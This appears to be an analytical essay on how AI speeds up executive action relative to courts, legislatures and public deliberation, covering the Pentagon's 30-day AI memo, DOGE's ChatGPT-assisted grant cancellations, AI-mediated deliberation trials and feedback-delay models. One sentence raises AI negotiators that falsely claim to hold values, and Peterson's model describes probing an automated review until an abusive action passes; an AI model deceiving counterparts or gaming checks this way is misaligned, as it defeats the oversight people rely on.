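In January 2026 the head of the Pentagon ordered the US military to get new AI models to its staff within 30 days of their public release. The memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, makes this a "primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that can't meet the deadline may lose contracts. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts the deadline with the 18 months Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available on a top-secret government cloud.

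The memo defends this speed by describing military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. This argument has some merit, because the best models improve within months and an opponent may already be using the newest ones. But the memo also lists testing, certification and security approval among the "blockers" to remove, and these are how the department would find out whether a model was safe to use.

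A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, so at its next meeting it could waive a safeguard that exists only in the department's own rules. Congress could protect such a safeguard by writing it into law, but that would normally take far longer than a month. The memo requires monthly progress reports to the deputy secretary but none to Congress.

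Enow, in *The 30-Day problem*, is calmer, noting that Congress still oversees the Pentagon and that the models must operate within existing law. Enow also warns against envying the speed of authoritarian governments. China's COVID-tracking apps wrongly confined large numbers of people, and the errors multiplied because people had no effective way to challenge a result. This is a good argument for keeping oversight, but oversight may still come too late. If a committee holds a hearing on an AI model three months after its release, the department may have already replaced it.

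Nobody could give Congress or the courts a similar order, because each chamber, committee and judge decides separately which tools to use. Their adoption of AI has been piecemeal. About a fifth of US state legislative staff reported using it by the end of 2024, and a few judges have consulted chatbots on their own initiative. France's parliament has a model to help with amendments, but the executive built it.

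The Pentagon memo, by comparison, promises leading models to three million civilian and military personnel. These figures measure different things, so they don't show how many years behind the other branches are. The difference in purpose may matter more. Legislatures are known to use AI mostly to summarise and draft text, which helps staff with their existing work but does little to help a legislature find out what an agency did last week.

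### Rulings that come too late

A court can find that a government broke the law and still be unable to undo the damage. DOGE's cancellation of humanities grants in 2025 is a well-documented example.

DOGE reviewed the grants quickly. Court exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies include a March 13 email about a "historical review of grants" and show that a DOGE employee gave ChatGPT 1,162 grant descriptions and asked for answers of fewer than 120 characters. By April 1, the National Endowment for the Humanities was sending cancellation letters. McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, describes the result as the largest mass termination of grants in the endowment's history.

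The grant holders then had to find lawyers and prepare a case. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) reports that the council and two other scholarly associations sued on May 1, 2025. Blair (2025), in *Federal judge sides with Oregon and federal councils*, reported that a judge in a related case ruled in August that the cuts were unlawful. McMahon also temporarily blocked some of the cancellations that year. The government had sent the first letters 19 days after the March email, and McMahon issued her final ruling on May 7, 2026, 401 days after those letters.

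By then, much of what the grants had paid for was gone. A museum that loses its funding in April cancels the exhibition, gives up the venue and lets the curator go, and the curator may have another job by the time a judge restores the grant. McMahon permanently barred the government from ending the grants, but the endowment had already laid off staff. The scholarly associations were still pursuing a separate appeal over the endowment's closed offices and abolished programmes, and the hearing was set for three weeks after their victory.

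*Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reports that government lawyers defended the cuts as a lawful way to carry out the president's directives and reduce discretionary spending. The best argument for acting fast is democratic. Voters elect a president for four years, and 401 days is more than a quarter of that. If every disputed cut had to wait for a final judgment, opponents could use up much of a term just by suing.

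But this argument holds only if the government used its speed to carry out a decision it had properly made. McMahon ruled that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants at all. She also found "not a scintilla of evidence" that its staff had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's reasons, the Miami Herald reported. DOGE therefore saved at least some of its time by skipping checks it should have made.

Winning in court may not restore the funding. In 2025 the Trump administration froze thousands of grants under two Biden-era laws on climate and infrastructure. Guillén (2026) reports in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants* that an appeals court ruled against the mass freeze in August 2026 but said it couldn't force agencies to pay out the grants. The courts are still arguing over whether ending a grant is a breach of contract. If it is, recipients may have to start again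 in a different court that handles money claims against the government.

Sometimes the government withdraws a disputed measure before the courts finish reviewing it. The White House budget office withdrew a memo that had paused a wide range of federal grants and loans. Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze* reports that the appeals court then threw out a judge's order against the pause because the dispute was over. Australian officials had tried something similar when they reduced Masterton's Robodebt to zero. The people challenging the measure may get what they wanted, but the government avoids a ruling that would stop it from trying again.

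Simple arithmetic shows how a faster executive makes all this worse. If it takes *a* disputed actions a month and courts need *j* months to rule on each, about

*a* × *j*

of them are in force without a final ruling at any time, assuming that judges don't suspend any. Two a month and a wait of 13 months give 26. If AI helps the executive raise that to ten a month, the number grows to 130, even if the extra cases don't slow the courts down. To get back to 26, judges would have to rule within about 11 weeks.

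Courts can step in earlier by issuing an injunction, an order that stops an action while the case continues so that the final ruling can still have an effect. In August 2026 an appeals court upheld an injunction that bars the EPA from cancelling $20 billion in climate grants, though the Supreme Court could still overturn it (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026, *Appeals court upholds injunction blocking EPA from axing $20B in climate grants*).

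They also require judges to act before hearing the full case. *Who Controls Constitutional Time?* illustrates this dilemma with the Supreme Court's 2016 decision to suspend the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's rule on power plant emissions, before lower courts had finished reviewing it. Waiting could have made the eventual judgment pointless. But people accept court rulings largely because judges take time, hear both sides and explain themselves, and judges do less of all three when they issue an emergency order. Emergency applications to the Court multiplied in the following years. If AI lets executives act faster, judges will face this choice more often.

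### What the next government inherits

The danger discussed so far is a government that acts too fast for its overseers. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models a slower danger, in which a well-meaning government automates its administration and then loses power to a successor that wants to escape control.

The model has three stages. It starts with safeguards such as separate duties for different officials and good ways to challenge decisions. These take years to build, so later decision-makers have to work with the ones they inherit. Agencies then come under pressure to deliver services more cheaply, and they adopt AI. Because a language model's judgments are uncertain, agencies turn them into fixed rules that either pass or flag each proposed action, to make them legally defensible. As the number of cases grows, people have time to examine fewer of the doubtful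 ones, and the rules have to become more standardised.

In the last stage, a new government takes over the system. If it wants to use a regulator against its opponents, it can draft an action, see whether the system flags it, reword it and try again. Eventually it may find a version that passes but still harms them. In a traditional agency, it would have to persuade many officials to bend the rules, and some would refuse or call a journalist.

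Peterson gives the chance that this covert method succeeds as

*p* = 1 − exp(−(*μ* + *ηxs*)),

where *x* is how much of the administration runs through the system, *s* is how standardised the review is (from 0 to 1), *η* is how easily insiders can exploit it, and *μ* is the risk that would exist without it. A hostile government can also break the law openly, with a chance of success *F*₀ that falls as records improve. The chance that at least one method works is

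*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₀)(1 − *p*).

An example with invented numbers shows how the two risks interact. Half of the administration uses the system (*x* = 0.5), with *η* = 1 and *μ* = 0.05. The chance of successful open abuse starts at 40 percent and falls steeply as review becomes more standardised (*F*₀ = 0.4 × exp(−5*s*)).

| Standardisation (*s*) | Open abuse succeeds | Covert abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
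|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 18% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 30% | 31% |
| 1 | Under 1% | 42% | 42% |

The first written rules and records help a great deal because they make flagrant abuse easy to spot. After that, little open abuse is left to prevent, and further standardisation mainly helps insiders learn what will pass scrutiny. In this example, a fully standardised system is almost as dangerous as one with no standard rules.

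Peterson also shows that a temporary problem can have lasting effects. A government might expand automation to clear a backlog, intending to scale it down later. But agencies come to depend on it, so later governments may reverse only part of the expansion. The system can then stay large enough to be dangerous long after the backlog is gone.

Peterson's model is theoretical, with no quantities estimated from real governments, and the percentages in the table apply only if a hostile government has already taken office. The humanities case better illustrates how few people a government needs, because two DOGE staff members and a chatbot sorted through more than a thousand grants. It doesn't fit the covert part of the model well, because DOGE's prompt was crude, the records survived and Judge McMahon was not deceived. A more careful successor could read her ruling and write a prompt that avoided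 everything she objected to.

The model suggests safeguards to build before automating. One is to limit how many versions of an action political leaders can submit for review. Another is to separate the people who run the tests from those who carry out the policy, so that the results are harder to learn from. Faster courts help too, since an abuse that passes review does less harm if a judge reverses it within weeks. Peterson also distinguishes records that help outsiders check decisions from rules that make approval predictable for insiders. In the model, better records alone always reduce the risk.

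### Equal tools for overseers

An obvious response to a faster executive is to give legislatures and courts equally good AI and the data it needs. Caputo expects such tools to let them inspect agencies' reasoning directly. A congressional committee could have a model read every cancellation letter a department sent that week and compare the cuts with what Congress had voted for, while the money was still available. Court staff could use a model to find the relevant documents in a large record and leave the decision to the judge.

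Legislatures and courts may find data about the executive's systems harder to get than AI tools. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose public health funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor introduced a secret algorithm. She could no longer stay in her family home. She won in court because the contractor couldn't show what standards it had applied or explain her result. A better AI model wouldn't have told the judge which factors the algorithm used. Katyal notes that companies often protect such systems as trade secrets, so people may never learn that a biased program decided their case.

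Under the Pentagon memo, any office that refuses a data request from the department's AI chief must justify the refusal within seven days, and a senior official can then settle the matter or pass it up to the deputy secretary. Congress could copy this rule in a statute that gives its committees a similar right to see the prompts, logs and test results behind an agency's AI-assisted decisions, with a judge to settle disputes.

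Security officials would object that every extra copy of classified or personal data is another chance for a leak. Committees could reduce the risk by examining sensitive records on the agency's own computers, but the agency might then be able to see what they were looking for. A parliament also loses some independence if it uses a model that the executive built, as in France, or buys the same one the ministries use, because it may miss the same mistakes they do.

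In many countries, judges are supposed to decide cases on the evidence the two sides present. A judge who used an AI model to search an agency's files would be investigating the case as well as deciding it, and neither side would have had a chance to respond to what the search found. It would be fairer to give the files to the people suing and let their lawyers search them.

AI also can't speed up every part of oversight. The humanities case took 371 days from lawsuit to ruling. If half of that time was spent on reading and writing, and AI made this work ten times faster, the case would still have taken 204 days. Hearings, deadlines for replies and the judge's thinking would take most of that time.

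Better tools don't help a legislature that doesn't want to scrutinize the executive. Under a 1976 US law, Congress is supposed to vote every six months on whether each national emergency should continue. Presidents had declared more than 60 by 2020, and Congress had almost never held the vote, even though its members could easily tell when one was due. Posner and Vermeule's view is well supported here, because a majority from the president's own party has little reason to look for the president's mistakes. Giving data rights to the minority party too would help, though it could use them to overwhelm an agency with requests.

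A last objection, based on Peterson's model, is that an agency that can see how its overseers' software scores each decision can practise until it gets a good score, just as a hostile government could with its own review system. But keeping the overseers' standards secret would be unfair to honest officials, who need to know the rules. Overseers could instead publish the legal standard but not disclose which decisions they will check, as tax authorities do with audits.

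## Public deliberation and consent

Courts and parliaments can stop a government that acts without authority, but they can't make the public agree with what it does. Agreement usually takes discussion, which can be very slow. In the early 2000s, critics of the US system for sharing out donated kidneys complained that it treated older patients unfairly and ignored medical urgency. Patients, doctors and other members of the public debated the rules over many rounds of feedback. After 20 years, they had a ten-variable formula that both doctors and patient groups praised. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* to ask whether AI could make public deliberation quick enough to guide more decisions.

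### The steps of a collective decision

People who decide something together usually have to learn the facts, hear each other's reasons, form a view, bargain and vote. The losers then have to accept the result. AI could shorten some of these steps far more than others.

| Step | What AI could shorten | What still takes people's time |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the facts | Finding, summarising and translating evidence | Reading it and deciding which sources to trust |
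| Hearing others' reasons | Grouping similar arguments and adding missing ones | Listening and replying |
| Forming a view | Finding gaps in a person's reasoning | Thinking it over and perhaps changing one's mind |
| Bargaining | Drafting compromises and predicting who would accept them | Winning the approval of the people each negotiator represents |
| Voting | Explaining the options and counting the votes | Campaigning, and giving everyone notice and a chance to vote |
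| Acceptance by the losers | Explaining how the result came about | Coming to see the process as fair and living with the outcome |

AI should save the most time in the first two steps, because they mostly involve handling text. It could also make them fairer. In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a chapter of the handbook by Pournaras and colleagues, Sharoff argues that public debate favours people who already know its vocabulary, and that AI could help others turn their experience into arguments.

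Bargaining is harder to speed up. Two AI agents could exchange thousands of offers overnight, but a union leader would still have to persuade the members to accept the deal. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI negotiators could commit to values as well as terms, so that each side could predict how the other would act in situations the contract doesn't cover. The paper leaves open how to detect an agent that falsely claims to hold such values.

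### Slowness as a design choice

Delay between the stages of government may be useful in itself. *Against Instantaneous Democracy* (Kuo, 2017) starts from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's account of government as a process of about ten stages. Someone has an idea, and legislators turn it into a bill, debate it and vote. The public then learns about the new law while agencies plan how to enforce it. Disputes follow, courts settle them, and people comply. Waldron thinks the time between stages lets a new rule "settle in", so people can plan their lives around it.

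Kuo adds that a democracy needs time between the public forming an opinion and the government acting on it. Social media has nearly closed that gap, because leaders and their followers can now respond to each other immediately. Kuo therefore sees slow courts as an advantage. When judges blocked the first version of President Trump's travel ban in 2017, the White House had to rewrite it, and the litigation gave people time to see what the ban meant in practice. By this reasoning, a government could use AI to draft a bill in an hour without doing harm, but using AI to enforce the new law the next morning would leave people no time to adjust.

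*Solidarity, Not Speed, for AI Governance* (Poggiali, 2025), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, makes a broader case for "strategic slowness" against leaders who use speed to escape accountability. Poggiali, who works for the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, calls dialogue and debate "the tempo of democracy". The essay's main example is the body that developed open standards for the early web, after talks between companies, engineers and the US government. The example is good evidence that consultation can produce useful rules, but not that consultation has to be slow.

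Delay also has drawbacks. During the kidney consultation, patients waited under the old rules. A pause keeps the existing rule in force, which helps the people who benefit from that rule. People also learn little from an extra six months if they spend none of it on the question.

Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, rejects the idea that democracies are too slow for a fast world. Governments struggle with slow-developing problems such as global warming and ageing populations, yet they may be able to regulate some fast-moving investments. Saward treats a democracy's tempo as something people can design. A country might keep its ordinary elections but add committees that ministers can't hurry, pauses for pilot projects, or referendums in several stages. It could also leave more decisions to towns or citizens' juries. The country could then act quickly on some matters and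 slowly on others.

Politicians can also choose how fast they appear to act. A mayor might promise urgent action in public while consulting widely in private, which protects careful work from public impatience. But a mayor can just as easily appear methodical while rushing a decision, so voters need some way to check how decisions are made.

Saward's view is more useful than a general defence of slowness because it allows a government to remove some delays and keep others. To choose well, the government needs to know what people do with the time a delay gives them. Experiments on AI and group discussion provide some evidence.

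### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. It tested the Habermas Machine, a system that Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Groups of up to five people in the UK considered political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without talking to each other directly. Each person wrote a short opinion, and the system looked for a statement that the whole group could support.

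One language model wrote candidate statements. A second model predicted how each participant would rank them, and the system counted the predicted rankings as votes. Participants then ranked the top statements themselves and criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to revise it. A round on one question took about 15 minutes.

Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that, in experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56 percent of cases, only slightly more than half. A clearer result is that AI-mediated groups ended up less divided, while groups that talked without a mediator did not. The results held in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members matched the UK population.

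The system wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. But participants spent nearly all of the 15 minutes reading, writing and ranking, so a faster model would save them almost no time. The larger benefit would be scale, because no human mediator could combine a thousand opinions. Tessler and colleagues suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results. Anyone could check a statement by comparing it with the ten texts it came from. But if two people at every table held the same minority view, that view might disappear in the first round even though 200 residents shared it.

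The evidence on minorities is mixed even for small groups. AI and human statements didn't differ significantly in how well they included minority views. After participants submitted criticisms, the system gave the minority more weight than its share of the group. Some people may welcome this as protection for minorities, but the majority might object if they noticed it.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews a more basic objection by Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise agreement may work against deliberation. In Volpe's reading, Habermas never said that discussion should aim at consensus. People arguing over whether to close a power station might all support a statement about clean energy and secure jobs, but still have to vote on the closure. Tessler and colleagues also warn that larger groups could end up with short, bland statements.

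These experiments took place in 2023 and used Chinchilla, a language model that was already dated when the results came out. Newer models probably write better statements, but people still need just as long to read and judge them.

### Later trials of AI in discussions

In a trial from October 2026, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how preparing with AI affects a discussion. The 1,173 American participants, in 391 groups of three, discussed public broadcasting, work requirements for the health programme Medicaid, or facial recognition by police. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasoning without arguing for either side. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

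The groups that had used the chatbot then held better discussions than the control group, by 0.31 standard deviations. About 62 percent of them scored above the control group's median. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed. Writing alone didn't improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did, which counts against the idea that more time to think is enough.

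The chatbot also led some people to revise their opinions earlier. Before the discussion, 30.1 percent of its users had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17.4 percent of those who watched the video. But by the end, opinions in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale.

The same Google model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores may be biased towards arguments in its own style. The researchers compared its scores with another model's and had people check 108 messages, which makes a large error less likely.

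Other trials have used AI during the discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which small groups discussed AI in healthcare for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, a bot added arguments that nobody had raised. This broadened the discussion even when participants knew that the bot was AI. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues tested an assistant that suggested ways to rephrase messages in divisive political conversations. It made people more willing to let opponents express their views, but didn't change their policy positions.

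Software can also replace a human moderator. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a moderator, meet by video with a moderator, or use an online platform without one. Opinions shifted in similar ways in all three settings, and results from a later study in Nepal were mostly consistent with this. Large events need many moderators, so automating the role could remove a bottleneck. Stanford's automated platform already runs many rooms at once, typically with 5 to 12 people in each, according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026). More people can take part on the same day, but each group still needs time to talk.

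An AI that helps people think could also push them towards an answer. Li and colleagues found no sign of this, since opinions moved in the same direction with and without the chatbot. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a broader test that compares how people's views change after talking to an AI with how they changed in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. The test could reveal an AI that pulls opinion in an unusual direction, though similar changes wouldn't prove that the AI had treated each person honestly.

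### Predicting what people would approve

Since people's time is the limit, some researchers want to save it by asking a sample of people for their views and having AI predict what they would think of other proposals. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) combines language models with social choice theory, the mathematics of turning many preferences into one decision.

If a city wants five statements to represent 100 residents, each statement should stand for 20 people. A language model writes possible statements and estimates how strongly each resident would agree with them, based on what that resident has already said. The method then compares the statements by their 20th-highest estimated rating, because at least 20 residents are expected to like a statement that much or more. It picks the statement with the highest such rating, sets aside the 20 residents expected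 to like it most, and repeats the process with the remaining residents until everyone has a statement.

Fish and colleagues tested the second round of this process on 50 random samples of 80 people. In about half of them, a single attempt at writing a statement came close to the highest possible rating. Other attempts did badly, so the system makes several and keeps the best. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) adds a limit on total words, so a fifth of the residents would be entitled to roughly 100 words of a 500-word summary. Unlike the Habermas Machine, this method leaves disagreement visible, but someone still has to decide between the statements.

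The same predictions could help a government act faster. Edelman and colleagues worry about a company whose AI obtains permits for a huge construction project before the people it would displace can organise. A regulator with a model of public opinion could respond in time by estimating what residents would accept. But Edelman and colleagues consider this only part of a solution, because the model isn't accountable to anyone and assumes people's preferences stay the same.

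One proposal is to give AI delegates a structured record of people's values, including the reasons behind them. In one method, an AI interviewer asks people how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in her situation, instead of recording them as "pro-life" or "pro-choice". Someone who began by citing the Bible might say that she should be able to talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser. The system links the values into a "moral graph" and finds the ones that participants favour in these judgments.

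Delegates could use such a graph to negotiate with a company's AI as fast as it makes offers, and leave a record of their reasoning for people to check. A list of reasons should be a better guide to unfamiliar cases than a list of past votes. But it may not settle them, because two people who both value family and community can disagree about whether a new railway is worth demolishing 200 homes. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is mostly theoretical so far.

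### Predicted and actual consent

Even a perfect prediction wouldn't be the same as consent, because it only describes what someone would probably do if asked. People give permission by voting, so a candidate who leads in a reliable poll on the eve of an election still doesn't take office until they have voted.

Elected representatives have the authority to make most decisions without asking voters because voters chose them, know who they are and can remove them. An AI delegate that a person has set up and can switch off has some of the same authority. A model that extends the views of 1,000 people to a whole country has much less, because most of the people it represents never agreed to take part.

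Predictions can also be right about nearly everyone and still get the result wrong. Suppose that 52 percent of residents oppose a plan and 48 percent support it. A model that correctly predicts every supporter but mistakes 5 percent of the opponents for supporters is right about 97.4 percent of residents. However, its predictions would show 50.6 percent support, and the plan would pass. Errors that lean in one direction do not cancel out the way random errors largely would, and covering more people does not fix this.

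People's views also change during deliberation. In the trial by Li and colleagues, they moved by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale in a half-hour session. A forecast from people's starting opinions would have missed that change. Predictions are therefore safer for preparing a vote than for replacing one. Officials could use them to find the issues on which people disagree most, but shouldn't drop every proposal that the model expects to fail, because discussion might win people over.

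### Correcting an AI delegate in time

The best evidence on AI delegates comes from a public website where Low, Duys and colleagues (*Habermolt*, 2026) let people set up AI agents to take part in discussions for them. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It then regularly checks for new discussions, joins those its notes seem to cover, writes an opinion and ranks the proposed group statements. Users can edit all of this at any time, and a weekly email shows them one recent action that may have misrepresented them.

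Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only 8 had ever revised one. This may not mean that the agents usually represented their users accurately, because the opinions they wrote unprompted were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes about the user didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

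Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may already hold more unusual views. Still, agents that fall back on the same stock answer would make one-sided errors, which can reverse a close vote. Low and colleagues also found that the site's winning statements were vague. Two AI judges rated them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how clearly they set out a course of action.

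Corrections can also come too late. When a user changes an agent's notes, this changes the agent's future opinions but not the ones it has already submitted. If an agent joined 20 discussions a week, the weekly email would leave out 19 of them. The delay does limited harm on Habermolt, because discussions stay open and the site recalculates the result after every edit, but a government that had approved a demolition couldn't keep revising its decision this way.

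If delegates made binding decisions, people would need a pause before each decision took effect, long enough to notice what their delegate had done and object. A two-week pause would make every decision take at least two weeks, however quickly the agents negotiated. Removing the pause would make the system much faster, but it would also remove people's control over their delegates, which was the main reason to trust a personal delegate more than an opinion poll. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how AI delegates can stay legitimate at speeds that rule out real-time human oversight.

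### Whether the losers accept the result

A vote settles a dispute only if the losing side accepts the result. Saward points to the concession speeches of John McCain in 2008 and Mitt Romney in 2012, who both congratulated Barack Obama after bitter campaigns and stressed the love of country they shared with him. AI could write such a speech in seconds, but the speech persuades the losing side's supporters because their own candidate gives it.

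There is little evidence on how people react when AI-assisted decisions go against them. In the moral graph study, 89 percent of a representative sample of Americans considered the process and its output fair, even if their own value hadn't won. That is encouraging, but the figure covers winners as well as losers, and several of the researchers who reported it in *Full-Stack Alignment* had developed the method. The participants were also deciding how a chatbot should give advice, and they might be less likely to consider a decision fair if it raised their taxes or closed their local hospital.

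Groups that used the Habermas Machine became less divided, but this doesn't show whether people would accept a decision they had opposed, because nobody had to live with one. Tessler and colleagues note that keeping participants apart may help them speak honestly, but gives them little chance to build trust or sympathy. People may also reject an algorithm's answer even when it is better than a human one. A stronger test would have some towns divide part of a real budget with an AI mediator and others with a human one. Researchers could then ask residents whose projects lost whether they accepted the result, once right after the decision and again a year later.

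## Feedback, delay and institutional failure

An institution fails as a whole when its responses keep coming too late for the problems it faces, or are so strong that they create new ones. A late ruling or a backlog, by contrast, is a fault in one procedure. AI can contribute to late responses by bringing problems to officials faster, and to excessive ones by letting officials act again before they know what their last decision did.

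### Government as steering

The political scientist Karl Deutsch compared governing to steering a ship. A steersman checks the ship's position against its course, turns the rudder and checks again, because the next turn depends on what the last one did. In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), Deutsch named four quantities that determine whether this correction succeeds (quoted at length in Powell, *An Analysis of Congressional Process*, 1985).

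| Quantity | Meaning | Effect on success | How AI could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | How far and how fast the target moves | Always harmful | New products, frauds and complaints arrive faster |
| Lag | Time between getting information about the target and acting on it | Always harmful | Drafting and sorting take less time, but hearings and notice periods don't |
| Gain | How much each correction actually changes | Helpful up to a point, then harmful | One change to a program affects every case |
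| Lead | How far ahead of its latest information a government can predict accurately | Always helpful | Forecasts improve, as long as old patterns still hold |

Deutsch wrote decades before modern AI, so the last column applies the theory and isn't part of it.

Policymakers need time to notice a problem and agree on a response, and consulting more people takes longer. Orders then have to reach the officials and citizens who will carry them out, and those people need time to change their habits. AI can help officials notice a problem, but the delay often has other causes. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, cite a field study of software that flagged fraudulent companies for a tax department. Even when inspectors confirmed that a flagged company didn't exist, the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting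 on the flags.

According to the Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback*, Jennifer Pahlka, who writes about government technology, has argued that fear of lawsuits often leads to rules that shield agency officials from feedback of every kind. If so, the courts that force an agency to give its reasons may also discourage it from finding out how well its policies work.

Gain is how strongly an institution responds to a problem. A weak response leaves the problem in place, while a strong one can overshoot. Automation tends to raise gain, as when Australia's Robodebt welfare debt scheme went from 20,000 investigations a year to about 20,000 letters a week.

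Powell wanted to turn Deutsch's theory into a computer model of Congress and listed the quantities it would need, but reported no results from one. The theory is therefore useful for choosing questions to ask about a government, but there is little evidence in it of how often governments fail in this way.

### Deciding more often on old information

A small example shows how speed can turn a working policy into a failing one. A public employment office suddenly finds itself 100 caseworkers short. Its staffing figures are always two months old. At each review, the manager hires enough people to fill 80 percent of the shortage in those figures, or lets people go if they show a surplus. The changes take effect before the next review. If *x* is the shortage and *t* counts the reviews, then

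*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t* − *d*),

where *k* is the share of the reported shortage that the manager corrects (0.8 here) and *d* is the age of the figures, measured in reviews. With a review every two months, the figures are one review old, so *d* = 1. If the manager switches to monthly reviews but the figures are still two months old, *d* = 2. The table shows the shortage under each schedule, with negative numbers for a surplus. In the last column, the manager also reviews monthly but corrects only 40 percent each time.

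| Month | Every two months, 80% | Every month, 80% | Every month, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 20 | −60 | 20 |
| 8 | −76 | 4 | −44 |
| 12 | 33 | 109 | 23 |
| 16 | 29 | −269 | 1 |
| 20 | −38 | 455 | −9 |
| 24 | 4 | −611 | 6 |

With reviews every two months, the manager overshoots, but the swings shrink and the office is only four people short after two years. With monthly reviews, the swings keep growing and the office ends up with 611 people too many, because the manager responds to the same old shortage too many times. The figures show the same 100 vacancies at three monthly reviews in a row, so the office hires 240 people to fill them. On the slower schedule, it hires 160 before the figures change.

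Mathematicians know exactly where the line falls. Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, gives the condition for the swings to die out, which in the notation used here is

0 < *k* < 2 cos(*dπ* / (2*d* + 1)).

This result appears in *A note on difference-delay equations* (Levin and May, 1976), published in a population biology journal. The upper limit is 1 when *d* = 1 and about 0.62 when *d* = 2, so correcting 80 percent is safe in the first case but not in the second. The limit keeps falling as the information gets older relative to the time between decisions. An agency that revised its guidance every month using two-year-old figures could safely correct only about 6 percent of the error each time. In November 2026, the newest public audit records for SNAP, the US food benefit, were about two years old.

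Monthly reviews can produce smaller swings than the original schedule if the manager takes smaller steps, as in the last column. Fresher figures would also help. With figures only one month old, monthly reviews at 80 percent would follow the same path as the first column in half the time.

The manager could also count recent hires that the figures don't yet show. After hiring 80 people, the manager would know that only 20 posts were still empty, hire 16 more the next month, and never overshoot. This is Deutsch's lead, and any competent manager would do it. Correcting this way is easy with staff, because each new employee fills exactly one post, but much harder with a change to benefit rules, because nobody knows its effect until the results come in. The example is most relevant to policies of that kind, though few officials would repeat the same mistake for two years without noticing.

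### Problems that grow faster than institutions

In the staffing example, the problem appears once and then changes only when the manager acts. Several writers are more worried about problems that keep growing. Huntington (1968), in *Political Order in Changing Societies*, tried to explain why political violence was rising in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Prolonged insurgencies had risen from 28 in 1958 to 42 in 1965. In the two decades after the Second World War, 17 of 20 Latin American countries had successful coups.

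Huntington argued that economic growth and education could undermine stable government, while many American scholars and officials at the time believed all three would advance together. People who moved to cities, learned to read and followed the news made new demands on the state. Parties, legislatures and bureaucracies grew too slowly to handle those demands, so frustrated groups turned to riots or coups. In Deutsch's terms, load was rising faster than governments could respond.

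Francis Fukuyama's 2006 foreword to the book describes an uncomfortable implication of this argument. If participation can outgrow institutions, a country might do better to build a strong state first, even a dictatorship, and hold elections later. By the same reasoning, a government today could make it harder to complain or sue until its offices had caught up with AI-written submissions. But Huntington ranked the Soviet Union with the United States and Britain as a state with strong institutions. Fukuyama says the Soviet Union later collapsed because its people, including many senior Communists, didn't believe it was legitimate. So an institution that stays orderly by ignoring what people want may be weaker than it looks.

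The evidence since 1968 is mixed. Fukuyama thinks the Iranian revolution fits the theory well, because rapid modernisation by the state united merchants and radical students against it. However, there was less political disorder in the four decades after the book than in the two before it, which suggests the problem was partly temporary. In a thesis on 27 European societies, Kelley found no sign of the patterns that Huntington and others had predicted when using simple correlations. After controlling for each country's level of development, Kelley found more instability where social mobilisation had outpaced economic growth, but the link was weak.

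Like the changes that Huntington studied, AI draws in people who used to stay out of public procedures. The share of US federal civil cases from self-represented plaintiffs has roughly doubled since ChatGPT's release, while the number of judgeships hasn't changed. But slow courts are much less serious than coups, and Schmitz and colleagues found mostly moderate strain even in offices that attributed a surge to AI. Huntington's theory also depends on people being shut out. A tenant who finally gets a complaint to the right office with a chatbot's help may trust the government more than before if someone responds.

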